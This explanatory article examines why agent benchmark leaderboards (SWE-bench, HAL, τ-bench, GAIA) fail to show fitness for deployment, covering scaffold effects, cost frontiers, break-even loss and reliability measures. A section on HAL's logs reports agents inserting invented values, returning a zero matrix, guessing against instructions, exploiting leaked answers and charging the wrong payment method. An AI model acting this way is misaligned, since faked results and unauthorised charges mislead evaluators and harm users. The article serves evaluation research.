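# Why leaderboard scores do not show whether an AI agent is fit for deployment

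## What a leaderboard score measures and what a deployment requires

An AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps. It reads something (a web page, a file, a customer's message), takes an action, observes the result and continues from there. Current agents have two parts. A large language model proposes what to do next, and a scaffold, which many authors call a "harness", is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its proposals. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as the model and scaffold together, because the model alone does not determine which actions it can take, where the system keeps its memory or how it recovers from errors.

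Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way of checking each result. A leaderboard ranks agents by their task score, the share of tasks they complete. Three benchmarks come up often. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant that take several steps, and usually some tools, to answer. τ-bench has the agent act as a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop, while a second language model plays the customer. SWE-bench has the agent resolve real issues from open-source Python projects by changing the code. Its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that human developers checked.

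Readers often use leaderboard rankings to choose a model or decide what to buy, as *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) points out for SWE-bench. Someone deploying an agent also needs to know what it costs, whether it succeeds every time, how it does on unfamiliar tasks, whether an attacker can turn it against its owner, whether it stays within its limits and how much human checking it needs.

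### How a task score comes about

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes one such measurement in detail. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the companies that develop the models, uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. For each task, the model receives a copy of the project's code, a description of the issue, and a prompt that lists the available tools and the token budget (tokens are the chunks of text a model reads and writes). The scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, then receives the output and a reminder of the remaining budget. The loop runs in a container without network access, and Epoch AI deletes the project's later history so that the agent cannot look up the human fix.

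When the model finishes or runs out of budget, a program runs the project's unit tests on the changed code. The task counts as 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The task score is the average, S = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)/n, where yᵢ is the result on task i and n is the number of tasks.

Most published scores come from a single run per task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) report in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that a SWE-bench Verified score varies by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run is used. Automatic graders can also pass work that a human would reject, as METR discusses in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Even if neither problem existed and every 1 (pass) and 0 (fail) were correct, the average would still leave out much of the information in the individual results.

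### What the average leaves out

A leaderboard score does not show which tasks the agent failed. The two leading entries that Liu and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified in July 2026 each resolve 396 of the 500 tasks, a score of 79.2%. Both resolve the same 378 tasks, and each resolves 18 that the other does not. A team whose work resembles one of those sets of 18 has a reason to prefer the entry that resolves it. This effect can be small, as in this case, where the two entries have the same result on 464 of the 500 tasks.

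The severity of a failure matters more. A firm that receives 1,000 invoices a month might want an agent to pay them, and two agents could each score 80% on this task. Agent R pays 800 correctly and returns the other 200 to the staff unpaid. Agent W also pays 800 correctly, but it sends the other 200 payments to the wrong account or in the wrong amount, and reports all 1,000 as done.

A clerk who needs six minutes per invoice can handle the 200 that Agent R returns each month in 20 hours. With Agent W, nobody knows which payments are wrong, so the firm has to check all 1,000 to find the 200 errors. At three minutes each, this takes 50 hours, and by then the money has been paid out. If the firm skips the check and each wrong payment costs $300 to correct, the errors cost $60,000 a month. Measuring the 80% more precisely would not reveal this difference, because the grader recorded both a refusal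 and a wrong payment as 0.

In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) propose a more detailed record that labels each failure twice, once for the kind of mistake (such as a wrong tool or a missed constraint) and once for its consequence (an unsafe side effect, a privacy leak, a wrong final state, an unnecessary cost or no impact). They keep the labels separate because the same mistake can have different consequences in different settings. They also distinguish acting from asking, refusing, stopping, confirming and recovering, and note that SWE-bench Verified does not measure whether an agent asked for clarification when an issue was ambiguous.

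A leaderboard score also leaves out cost. The same paper rates 15 agent benchmarks on what they cover and finds none that treats efficiency, meaning steps, time and money, as a main measure across tasks. The ratings are the paper's own judgements, but readers can easily confirm the gap from the formula above, which has no term for cost.

### The score belongs to a model and a scaffold together

A leaderboard score depends partly on the scaffold used to run the model, but leaderboards often list results under the model's name. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* interprets these figures as percentage points, on a chart where scores run from about 55% to 72%. Epoch AI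 judged that the scaffold had a larger effect than any other choice in setting up the benchmark.

The public leaderboard shows an even wider range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, appears there with nine scaffolds, and Liu and colleagues count between 168 and 317 resolved tasks across them, a spread of 29.8 points. The top thirty entries on the leaderboard span only 8.8 points. Scaffolds don't explain all of the larger spread, since different teams submitted these entries on different dates, and even repeat entries of the same model with the same scaffold differ by a median of 5.4 points.

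A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Its score measures how few actions an agent needs compared with people, so it is not simply the share of tasks completed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from September 2026 for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the Standard harness, a minimal scaffold that is the same for every company's models. It scored 99.9% for about $19,000 with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed.

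These two headline figures also differ in how much reasoning the testers allowed, but that does not explain the gap. At the maximum setting, the score is 62.7% without the adapter and 98.6% with it. With reasoning effort set to none, the score with the adapter is still 96.7%.

The difference lies in what the model can remember. Under the Standard harness, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. OpenAI had already argued for such features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold at the time discarded the hidden reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000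 characters. With both settings changed, the model's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, agreed that general-purpose settings open to all customers are fair if testers state the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

The headline of that article repeats OpenAI's claim that the new settings put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 38.3% against 30.2%. The claim may be true, but these numbers do not establish it, because the 38.3% comes from the public tasks and the 30.2% from a semi-private set. Sol does better on the public tasks even with the official scaffold (13.3% against 7.8%). Many outlets made a similar mistake after the September results, when they compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's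 *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did so. With the same scaffold as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a new scaffold changes agents' scores but roughly preserves their order, partly because it is hard to build a scaffold that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one. The order is less reliable when the models are closer in ability. Liu and colleagues found two scaffolds, one of which does better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other with GPT-4o, so no fixed correction for the scaffold could recover a ranking of the models.

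A leaderboard ranking is fairly reliable for a buyer who will run exactly the agent that was tested, but much less so for one who puts the top-ranked model into their own scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far rankings on nine benchmarks would hold up under new tasks, using a coefficient that runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all lasting difference). For complete agents, meaning a given model with a given scaffold, the coefficient is between 0.94 and 0.99. For models, whose ranking would also have to hold up under a change of scaffold, it is between 0.15 and 0.84, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would add at most about 0.10.

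### Fitness for a particular use

Even a perfectly reliable ranking of complete agents holds only for tasks like those in the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues state this limit themselves: that a result carries over to new tasks of the same construction does not show that the benchmark represents real uses. Fitness for deployment is therefore a relation between an agent and a use, and to describe the use one has to settle at least the following:

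- which tasks will arrive, and how far they differ from the benchmark's;
- what harm a failure does, and whether anyone can undo it;
- who checks the agent's work, and how long that takes;
- who can place text in front of the agent in order to misdirect it;
- how much money and time the work may cost.

An agent is fit for a use if its results under the conditions of that use are acceptable and it compares well with the alternatives, which include using another agent or none.

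The invoice example shows why the definition has to include how the agent will be used. Agent R looked clearly better when payments went out unchecked. Suppose instead that company policy requires a clerk to approve every payment, which takes three minutes each. With Agent R, the clerk approves 800 payments (40 hours) and handles 200 refusals from scratch (20 hours), for a total of 60 hours. With Agent W, the clerk checks 1,000 proposed payments (50 hours) and corrects the 200 wrong ones. If each correction takes only two minutes, because most of the form is right, the total is just under 57 hours and Agent W is slightly better. The agents and their task scores are the same, but the approval step has removed most of the harm that a wrong payment could do.

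### When an omission changes the choice

Critics of leaderboards often make two claims without separating them. The first is that a task score omits some property, such as cost or resistance to attack. This is nearly always true, and the formula for the score is enough to prove it. The second is that the omission changes which agent a buyer should choose, which has to be tested with data. If the agents with the highest task scores were also the cheapest and the hardest to attack, a buyer could pick the right agent from the task score alone.

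To test the claim about choice, researchers measure several agents on both properties and compare the two rankings. The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. It equals 1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and lies around 0 when they have no consistent relation. Take five invented agents:

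| Agent | Rank by task score | Rank by cost (1 = cheapest) | Rank by resistance to attack (1 = most resistant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The rankings by task score and by cost differ only for A and B, by one place each, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. For the rankings by task score and by resistance to attack, Σd² = 0 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0.

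Where the correlation is high, the leaderboard ranks A first, but a buyer who cares mainly about cost should choose B. A remains the top choice where the correlation is zero, because it is both the best at the tasks and the hardest to attack. Rank correlation is useful evidence of whether two properties generally go together, but it summarises the whole field, and a buyer needs only one agent, usually from near the top. It is therefore a poor substitute for checking which agent comes first.

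Correlations between rankings are also less reliable when they cover only a few agents. With five agents, two unrelated rankings reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, and real comparisons often include only slightly more agents. Hardy and colleagues compared average scores across their nine benchmarks with scores on an outside benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, for the seven models the two had in common. The correlation was 0.52 (on Kendall's coefficient, a rank correlation similar to Spearman's), with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.87, which is compatible with both close agreement and no agreement.

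A change of order also means more when the scores are far apart. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues compared each of the top thirty entries with its neighbour, task by task, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. The top eight entries resolve between 382 and 396 tasks, and none of the other seven differs significantly from the leader on the same test. Almost any difference in price or safety is reason enough to choose one of these eight over another, and finding such a difference does little to discredit the leaderboard, which had not really ranked them. Passing over an agent that leads by twenty points would require a much larger difference in some other property.

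## Cost and shortcuts in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Cost is the easiest property to add to a leaderboard, because model providers charge by the token and a scaffold can count the tokens it sends and receives. Yet evaluations of agents rarely reported cost when Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that they had to. Anyone can raise an agent's accuracy by letting it try again, so a higher score may come from more spending rather than a better agent. AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, solved almost no problems in a single attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million.

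They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, in a version that includes example tests for each one. Three published agents run the model's code on those tests and respond to a failure in elaborate ways. LDB debugs the code, LATS explores alternative versions, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again. Kapoor and Stroebl's team compared them with three baselines that do very little:

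- retry, which calls the same model again, up to five times, until the code passes the example tests;
- warming, which does the same but gradually raises the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's output varies;
- escalation, which starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one only when the tests fail.

Over five runs of each, warming was about as accurate as the best of the published agents, with no significant difference. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS over 50 times more. Escalation was more accurate than LDB running on GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much. None of the papers that introduced the three agents reported cost as a main result.

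The baselines depend on HumanEval's free and immediate signal that an attempt has failed, which many deployments lack. A firm whose agent answers customers' letters has no example tests, so it cannot retry until they pass. *AI Agents That Matter* also leaves open whether the elaborate designs help on harder problems such as those in SWE-bench. The case for reporting cost holds either way, because without a cost figure nobody could have noticed that the simple methods did as well.

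The paper also explains that a buyer needs the cost in dollars because stand-ins, such as the number of parameters a model uses, can mislead. The French company Mistral promoted one of its models with a chart of active parameters that made its earlier model Mixtral 8x7B look about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral. Researchers who study model design often prefer such stand-ins because prices fall over time, which would make old results hard to compare.

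### Accuracy and cost on nine benchmarks

After that paper, the same Princeton group built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) with collaborators elsewhere and published the first results in October 2025. In its final version, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. A run is one agent's attempt at one task. The benchmarks cover web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. They include GAIA, the airline tasks of τ-bench and a sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

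The same software runs every agent, logs each call to a model and calculates the cost by multiplying the tokens by September 2025 prices. Claude Opus 4.1 then cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40.

For each benchmark, HAL plots accuracy against cost and draws the Pareto frontier, the line through the agents that offer the most accuracy for their cost. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from published research, is a convenient example. These are six of the models that ran on it with the same scaffold:

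| Model (reasoning effort) | Task score | Cost of all 102 tasks | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | 33.3% | $11.69 | yes |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 30.4% | $18.26 | no |
| o4-mini (low) | 27.4% | $3.95 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 27.4% | $33.37 | no |
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.7% | $2.09 | no |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | $0.19 | yes |

o3 solves more tasks than GPT-5 for less money, and o4-mini solves as many as Claude Opus 4.1 for about an eighth of the cost, so neither GPT-5 nor Claude Opus 4.1 is on the frontier.

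No model in the table is both cheaper and more accurate than DeepSeek V3, but HAL still leaves it off the frontier because a buyer can mix two agents. Sending a random half of the tasks to o4-mini and the other half to Gemini 2.0 Flash costs about as much as using DeepSeek V3 and would solve about 20% of the tasks on average. HAL's frontier therefore consists of straight lines between the best agents. It starts at zero accuracy and zero cost because a buyer can choose to use no agent. This assumes that a failed attempt does no more harm than no attempt, which was false for Agent W in the invoice example.

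On average, fewer than a third of the models are on the frontier of a given benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash is on it for seven of the nine benchmarks, and GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort for four each. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.1, is on the frontier of only one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published papers from their code. It scored 51.1% there at a cost of $412. With more reasoning, it scored 42.2% at a cost of $510.

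A buyer also can't be very confident that a model that ranks high on one benchmark will rank high on another. Between pairs of HAL's benchmarks, the rank correlation of the models' accuracies averages 0.46 and ranges from 0.07 to 0.80.

In HAL's results for Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold cost $171 and scored 42.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40.0%. The second agent cost about nine times as much and was slightly less accurate, so a buyer who compared only their accuracy would still have chosen correctly.

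The scaffolds had more effect on the order of the models. Sonnet 4 led GPT-5 by 40.0% to 32.0% with Browser-Use but trailed it by 36.7% to 42.3% with SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models with SeeAct, although OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is an exception in their results.

Cost does decide the choice between the top agents on the SWE-bench sample. Four agents with the same scaffold tie for first place at 54%, but their costs range from $259 for o4-mini at low effort to $1,790 for Claude Opus 4.1. These costs are somewhat too high because HAL did not yet subtract providers' discounts for repeated input.

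More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues compared a higher and a lower reasoning setting in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and found no gain in 21 of them. Accuracy fell in only 17 and was unchanged in the other 4, so the claim in their abstract that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs is overstated. Some changes were large. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 54% to 32% on τ-bench, while o4-mini rose from 31% to 58% on problems from a programming olympiad. Some of the smaller changes are probably noise, because most of these scores come from a single run. Repeating the more expensive benchmarks would have cost thousands of dollars per model.

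HAL also plots its frontiers using tokens instead of dollars, and they look quite different. An agent that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $22.50 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $2.25 with GPT-5. Opus 4.1 can therefore use tokens efficiently and still be poor value for money. It is on the token frontier in three of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but on the dollar frontier in only one.

HAL's dollar figures go out of date quickly because providers change their prices. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. HAL's token counts remain valid when prices change, so a buyer can estimate current costs by multiplying them by current prices. This estimate may still be wrong, because providers sometimes replace one version of a model with another under the same name.

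HAL has no usable figures for latency, the time an agent takes to finish a task. It ran hundreds of tasks in parallel, and providers' limits on simultaneous requests would have distorted the times. For an agent that talks to waiting customers, the lack of latency figures may be a more serious problem than an outdated price.

### When the more expensive agent is worth its price

The agent with the highest task score is always on the frontier, unless a cheaper agent ties with it. The frontier alone therefore never justifies choosing a lower-scoring agent over the top scorer. To decide whether a cheaper agent is good enough, a buyer also has to know what a failure costs.

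Let c be the price of one attempt, p the probability that the attempt succeeds, and L the loss from a failure, such as the cost of having a person do the task again. The expected cost of a task is then c + (1 − p)L. The more expensive agent, with price c₁ and success rate p₁, is the better choice over a cheaper one with c₂ and p₂ if

c₁ + (1 − p₁)L < c₂ + (1 − p₂)L.

Rearranging gives L > (c₁ − c₂)/(p₁ − p₂), provided the more expensive agent succeeds more often. The break-even loss is the difference in price divided by the difference in success rate.

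Suppose one agent succeeds 30% of the time at $1.00 per attempt and another succeeds 27% of the time at $0.20. Including losses from failures, their expected costs per attempt are equal when a failure costs $0.80/0.03, or about $27. If a failure costs $10, the expected costs are $8.00 and $7.50, so the cheaper agent is better. If a failure costs $50, they are $36.00 and $36.70, so the more expensive agent is slightly better.

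The success rates in this example are close to those of GPT-5 and o4-mini on ScienceAgentBench, but the real prices were much lower. GPT-5 cost nearly five times as much as o4-mini, but the prices per task were only 18 cents and 4 cents. GPT-5 solved three more of the 102 tasks and cost $14.31 more in total, or $4.77 for each additional success. Anyone who loses more than $5 when an analysis fails should therefore prefer GPT-5 to o4-mini, though o3 is a better choice than either. The rule depends on the difference in dollars, so the ratio of the two prices is a poor guide.

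The rule is also very sensitive to the difference in success rates, which is often its least certain number. At the illustrative prices, the break-even loss would be $80 if the true difference were one point and $13 if it were six. When two agents each attempt 102 tasks once and solve about 30% of them, the difference between their scores has a standard error of roughly six points, or somewhat less if both tend to fail on the same tasks. A measured difference of three points is therefore compatible with no true difference, in which case paying more would not raise the success rate.

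The calculation also assumes that L is the same for both agents. If the more expensive agent's failures cost $10 on average and the cheaper agent's cost $12, the expected costs become $8.00 and $8.96, so the more expensive agent is now better even though both losses are far below $27. A small difference in how badly agents fail can matter more than a small difference in how often they fail. The price c should also include the time of anyone who checks the work, which is the largest factor when a later section compares two clinical agents.

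HAL's models are more than a year old, but the same pattern appears in recent results. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 combinations of model and scaffold on 77 tasks in Unity, a program for building video games. Each task has a set of hidden tests, and the score is the average share of tests passed, so agents get credit for partly finished work. Cost per task varied about 60-fold and scores about threefold.

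OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex scaffold came first with 72.5%, at $24.88 per task. Grok 4.5 with Grok Build scored 71.2% at $7.99, which is 1.3 points lower and 67.9% cheaper. By the break-even rule, Sol is worth its price over Grok 4.5 only if a completely failed task costs more than about $1,300, assuming a partial failure costs proportionally less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 66.4% at $1.94. Grok 4.5 is a better choice than Luna if a failed task costs more than about $126. Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code is never the best choice, whatever a failure costs, because it cost $49.81 per task and scored slightly below Sol.

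Each agent made one attempt per task, and a single task out of 77 contributes 1.3 points to the score, so Zhou and colleagues' results are only weak evidence that Sol is better than Grok 4.5 overall. The difference is larger on the 23 hardest tasks, where Sol scored 60.1% and Grok 4.5 scored 49.4%. If their prices on those tasks were close to their averages, the break-even loss falls to about $160, and a studio with mostly difficult work could reasonably choose Sol. Speed is no reason to pay more for Sol, which took about 19 minutes per task compared with about 14 for Grok 4.5.

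### What the logs contained

All of these calculations take the success rate at face value, but HAL's logs contain several reasons to be careful with it. Kapoor and colleagues searched 2,184 logs from four benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to look for behaviour a researcher describes. They checked samples of the flagged runs by hand and agreed with the tool in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They did not measure how many instances of the behaviour it missed.

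On AssistantBench, a benchmark of time-consuming web searches, agents came across the correct answer online eight times in roughly 400 runs, either on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, or in a research paper. In at least two of these cases, the agent did not use the answer it found. HAL used only 33 of the benchmark's tasks, so a single copied answer can add three points to an agent's score, and the top two agents are less than four points apart. A copied answer does not show whether the agent can research a question whose answer nobody has posted.

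AssistantBench's instructions also prohibit guessing. Some agents guessed anyway and scored higher for it, while Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even though it had found the information it needed. The ranking therefore partly reflects how willing each agent is to guess, and a buyer who would rather have no answer than a wrong one might rank the agents differently.

Other agents produced outputs without doing the work. On CORE-Bench, an agent running DeepSeek V3 could not get a paper's code to run, so it inserted invented values into the file. Another, running o4-mini, guessed the results from prior knowledge. On SciCode, where agents write scientific programs, one running Gemini 2.0 Flash returned a fixed matrix of zeros instead of doing the calculation. When such an output passes the tests, it earns the same credit as a reproduced paper or a working program. Kapoor and colleagues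 give examples of this behaviour but no rate for each agent, so it is unclear whether removing these passes would change the agents' ranking.

The most harmful actions occurred in the airline tasks of τ-bench. An agent running Claude Opus 4.1 paid for a booking with the wrong credit card and could not reverse the payment. With more reasoning, the same model charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. As with the invoices, the task score does not distinguish such errors from a refusal to act. The break-even rule accounts for the difference in L, which a buyer would have to estimate separately for each agent. HAL provides too few examples to estimate L, but the same group's later reliability study, covered in the next section, measured violations of this kind.

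These examples come from a seriously flawed scaffold, the official one in τ-bench's code repository. It gives the model a few worked examples before each task, and Docent's results showed that some of these were actual test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on the runs, and they discarded all the scores. An agent could succeed by copying an example, so any accuracy figure from this scaffold is meaningless, including those of other teams that may have used it. The wrong payments still count as failures, because the agents made them despite the extra help.

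HAL's published τ-bench ranking uses the group's own generalist scaffold instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first, having completed 56% of the tasks for $42. Claude Opus 4.1 completed one fewer task and cost $180.

Some errors make the agents' scores too low. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks on AssistantBench, CORE-Bench and SciCode, the agent ran into an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. A buyer with a more stable system might see higher success rates, and perhaps a different ranking if these obstacles affected some agents more than others.

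The generalist scaffold turned out to have leaks as well, this time on GAIA. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three ways to reach the answers, or to make finding them easier, that the group found and closed in 2026:

- The file that held each question also contained the correct answer. The scaffold passed only the question to the agent, but the agent could open the folder where the full file was stored.
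- The paths of attached files included the name of the benchmark, which gave the agent a term to search for.
- Several websites hosted copies of the answers, and in many cases an agent went straight to one of them.

The group removed the answers from the file and the benchmark's name from the paths, and it blocked the common sites that host copies.

These leaks also matter for HAL's cost comparison. In its full GAIA results, all five agents on the frontier use the generalist scaffold, including Claude Opus 4, which has the highest score at 64.8%. The 2026 audit does not show how many of those earlier successes relied on a leaked answer. It also found faults that had lowered scores, including a missing software component that made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. Corrected scores could therefore be lower or higher, and the frontier could include different agents.

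## Repeated runs and reworded requests in the Princeton reliability study

Most of HAL's scores come from one run per task, so they do not show whether an agent that solved a task once would solve it again. The group behind HAL has since announced on Princeton University's *HAL* page that it has paused adding new models to the leaderboard to concentrate on measuring reliability.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that came out between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with one scaffold for each benchmark. Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, the researchers changed the conditions in one of three ways:

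- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words.
- The test software made calls to tools fail with a probability of 0.2, for example with a timeout or a server error.
- The tools returned the same information in a different form, with renamed fields or times written as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00".

After each task, the agent also rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was in its result.

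Rabanser and colleagues calculate twelve measures from these runs and sort them into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still succeeds when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it will fail. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. The study does not cover deliberate attacks.

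τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but an earlier audit had found wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues dropped those. Accuracy was much higher on the remaining tasks. Agents also looked better calibrated, because an agent that confidently solves a task seems overconfident when the answer key is wrong. HAL's own τ-bench ranking still included the faulty tasks. For GAIA, the final version of the study uses the scaffold with the answer leaks closed.

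### Two agents that fail in different ways

The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. If p is the agent's chance of solving a given task, pass^k is the average of pᵏ over all tasks, and pass^1 is the ordinary task score.

Suppose Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, while Agent B always solves 75% of the tasks and never solves the rest:

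| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass^1 (task score) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| pass^2 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| At least one success in four attempts | 0.998 | 0.75 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

The last row is Rabanser and colleagues' measure of whether repeated attempts end the same way. For each task, they take the share of successful runs, p̂, and average over the tasks:

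outcome consistency = average of (2p̂ − 1)².

A task contributes 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

Agent A beats agent B on a single run but falls behind when each must succeed twice. A can still be the better choice. A firm that receives 1,000 different requests a month gets 200 failures from A and 250 from B, so A is better if the firm cannot tell failures from successes. A is also better if failures show up immediately, as they did on HumanEval, because a second attempt raises A's success rate to 96% and leaves B's unchanged.

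Agent B becomes the better choice if the firm can learn which requests B fails on. The firm can then give those 250 to its staff, and B completes the other 750 without an error. Agent A's failures could fall on any of the 1,000 requests.

Inconsistency can also be harmful in itself. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's AI agent that approves a refund on three attempts and denies it on two, so customers in the same situation get different answers. The same variation would only be annoying in a coding assistant whose user reviews every suggestion.

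Repeated attempts can change the ranking of real agents too. Mazaheri and Mazaheri examined a snapshot of the τ-bench leaderboard run by Sierra, which created the benchmark, and found that entries ranked differently on pass^1 and pass^4. Even strong systems scored lower as k rose. The snapshot is weak evidence about particular models because the leaderboard keeps changing and its entries are not a controlled comparison.

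The final formula for outcome consistency corrects a mistake in the preprint, where any task without a unanimous result scored 0. A task with four successes in five runs therefore scored the same as one with three. The mistake came from using a variance estimate that is always too large for pass/fail results, and Princeton University credits four readers with independently pointing it out. Consistency scores from the preprint, and from articles about it, are not comparable with the final ones.

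With only five runs, even the corrected formula overstates how consistent agents are. Agent A would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because it would solve some tasks five times in a row by luck. The error is largest for inconsistent agents, so the true differences between agents are probably larger than the published ones.

### Rewording, confidence and broken rules

Prompt robustness compares an agent's accuracy on reworded requests with its accuracy on the original ones:

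prompt robustness = min(accuracy on reworded requests / accuracy on original requests, 1).

An agent that drops from 80% to 68% on the reworded requests scores 0.85 (68/80). An agent that does better on them scores 1, the maximum. The study measures robustness to faults and to changed formats with the same ratio.

Predictability has two parts. Calibration is whether stated confidence matches the actual success rate, so that an agent succeeds in about 80% of the cases in which it claims 80% confidence. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues group the results by stated confidence and calculate

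calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) · |ȳ_b − c̄_b|,

where n_b is the number of results in group b, N is the total, ȳ_b is the share of successes in the group and c̄_b is its average confidence.

Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails:

discrimination = (success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence) / (all success–failure pairs).

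Random confidence ratings would score about 0.5. An agent can be well calibrated without discriminating at all. If it reports 80% confidence on each of 100 tasks and solves 80 of them, its calibration is perfect, but its ratings don't distinguish the 20 failures from the 80 successes. A firm that wants to send only doubtful cases to a person therefore needs an agent with good discrimination.

The Brier score combines both parts. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

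The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Predictability is the Brier score alone, and robustness is the average of the three ratios. Consistency gives equal weight to the outcome, the sequence of actions and the resources used, such as money and time. Outcome consistency therefore makes up only a ninth of the overall score, the same share as consistency in resource use. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that these weights are a choice and suggest that users adjust them.

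The researchers leave safety out of the average because a good average could hide rare but serious harm. To measure safety, they use GPT-4o to check the record of each run for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check or changing a booking without permission. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity of the violations. On τ-bench, the most common violations are wrong charges and refunds, similar to the wrong payments in HAL's logs.

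Violation rates, averaged over both benchmarks, range from about 1% for the most accurate agent to 33% for the least accurate. A buyer who picked the agent with the highest task score would therefore also have got the lowest violation rate.

The severity scores are too weak a basis for estimating L, the break-even rule's term for the loss from a failure. On GAIA, where agents almost never broke a rule, each agent's severity score is exactly 0.50 or 1.00, which suggests that it rests on very few cases. The conversion of the judge's ratings into scores is also lenient. The instructions given to the judge, GPT-4o, class an exposure of personal data as "high" severity, but most such cases count as medium in the score.

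### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that reliability has risen much less than accuracy over 24 months of new models. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

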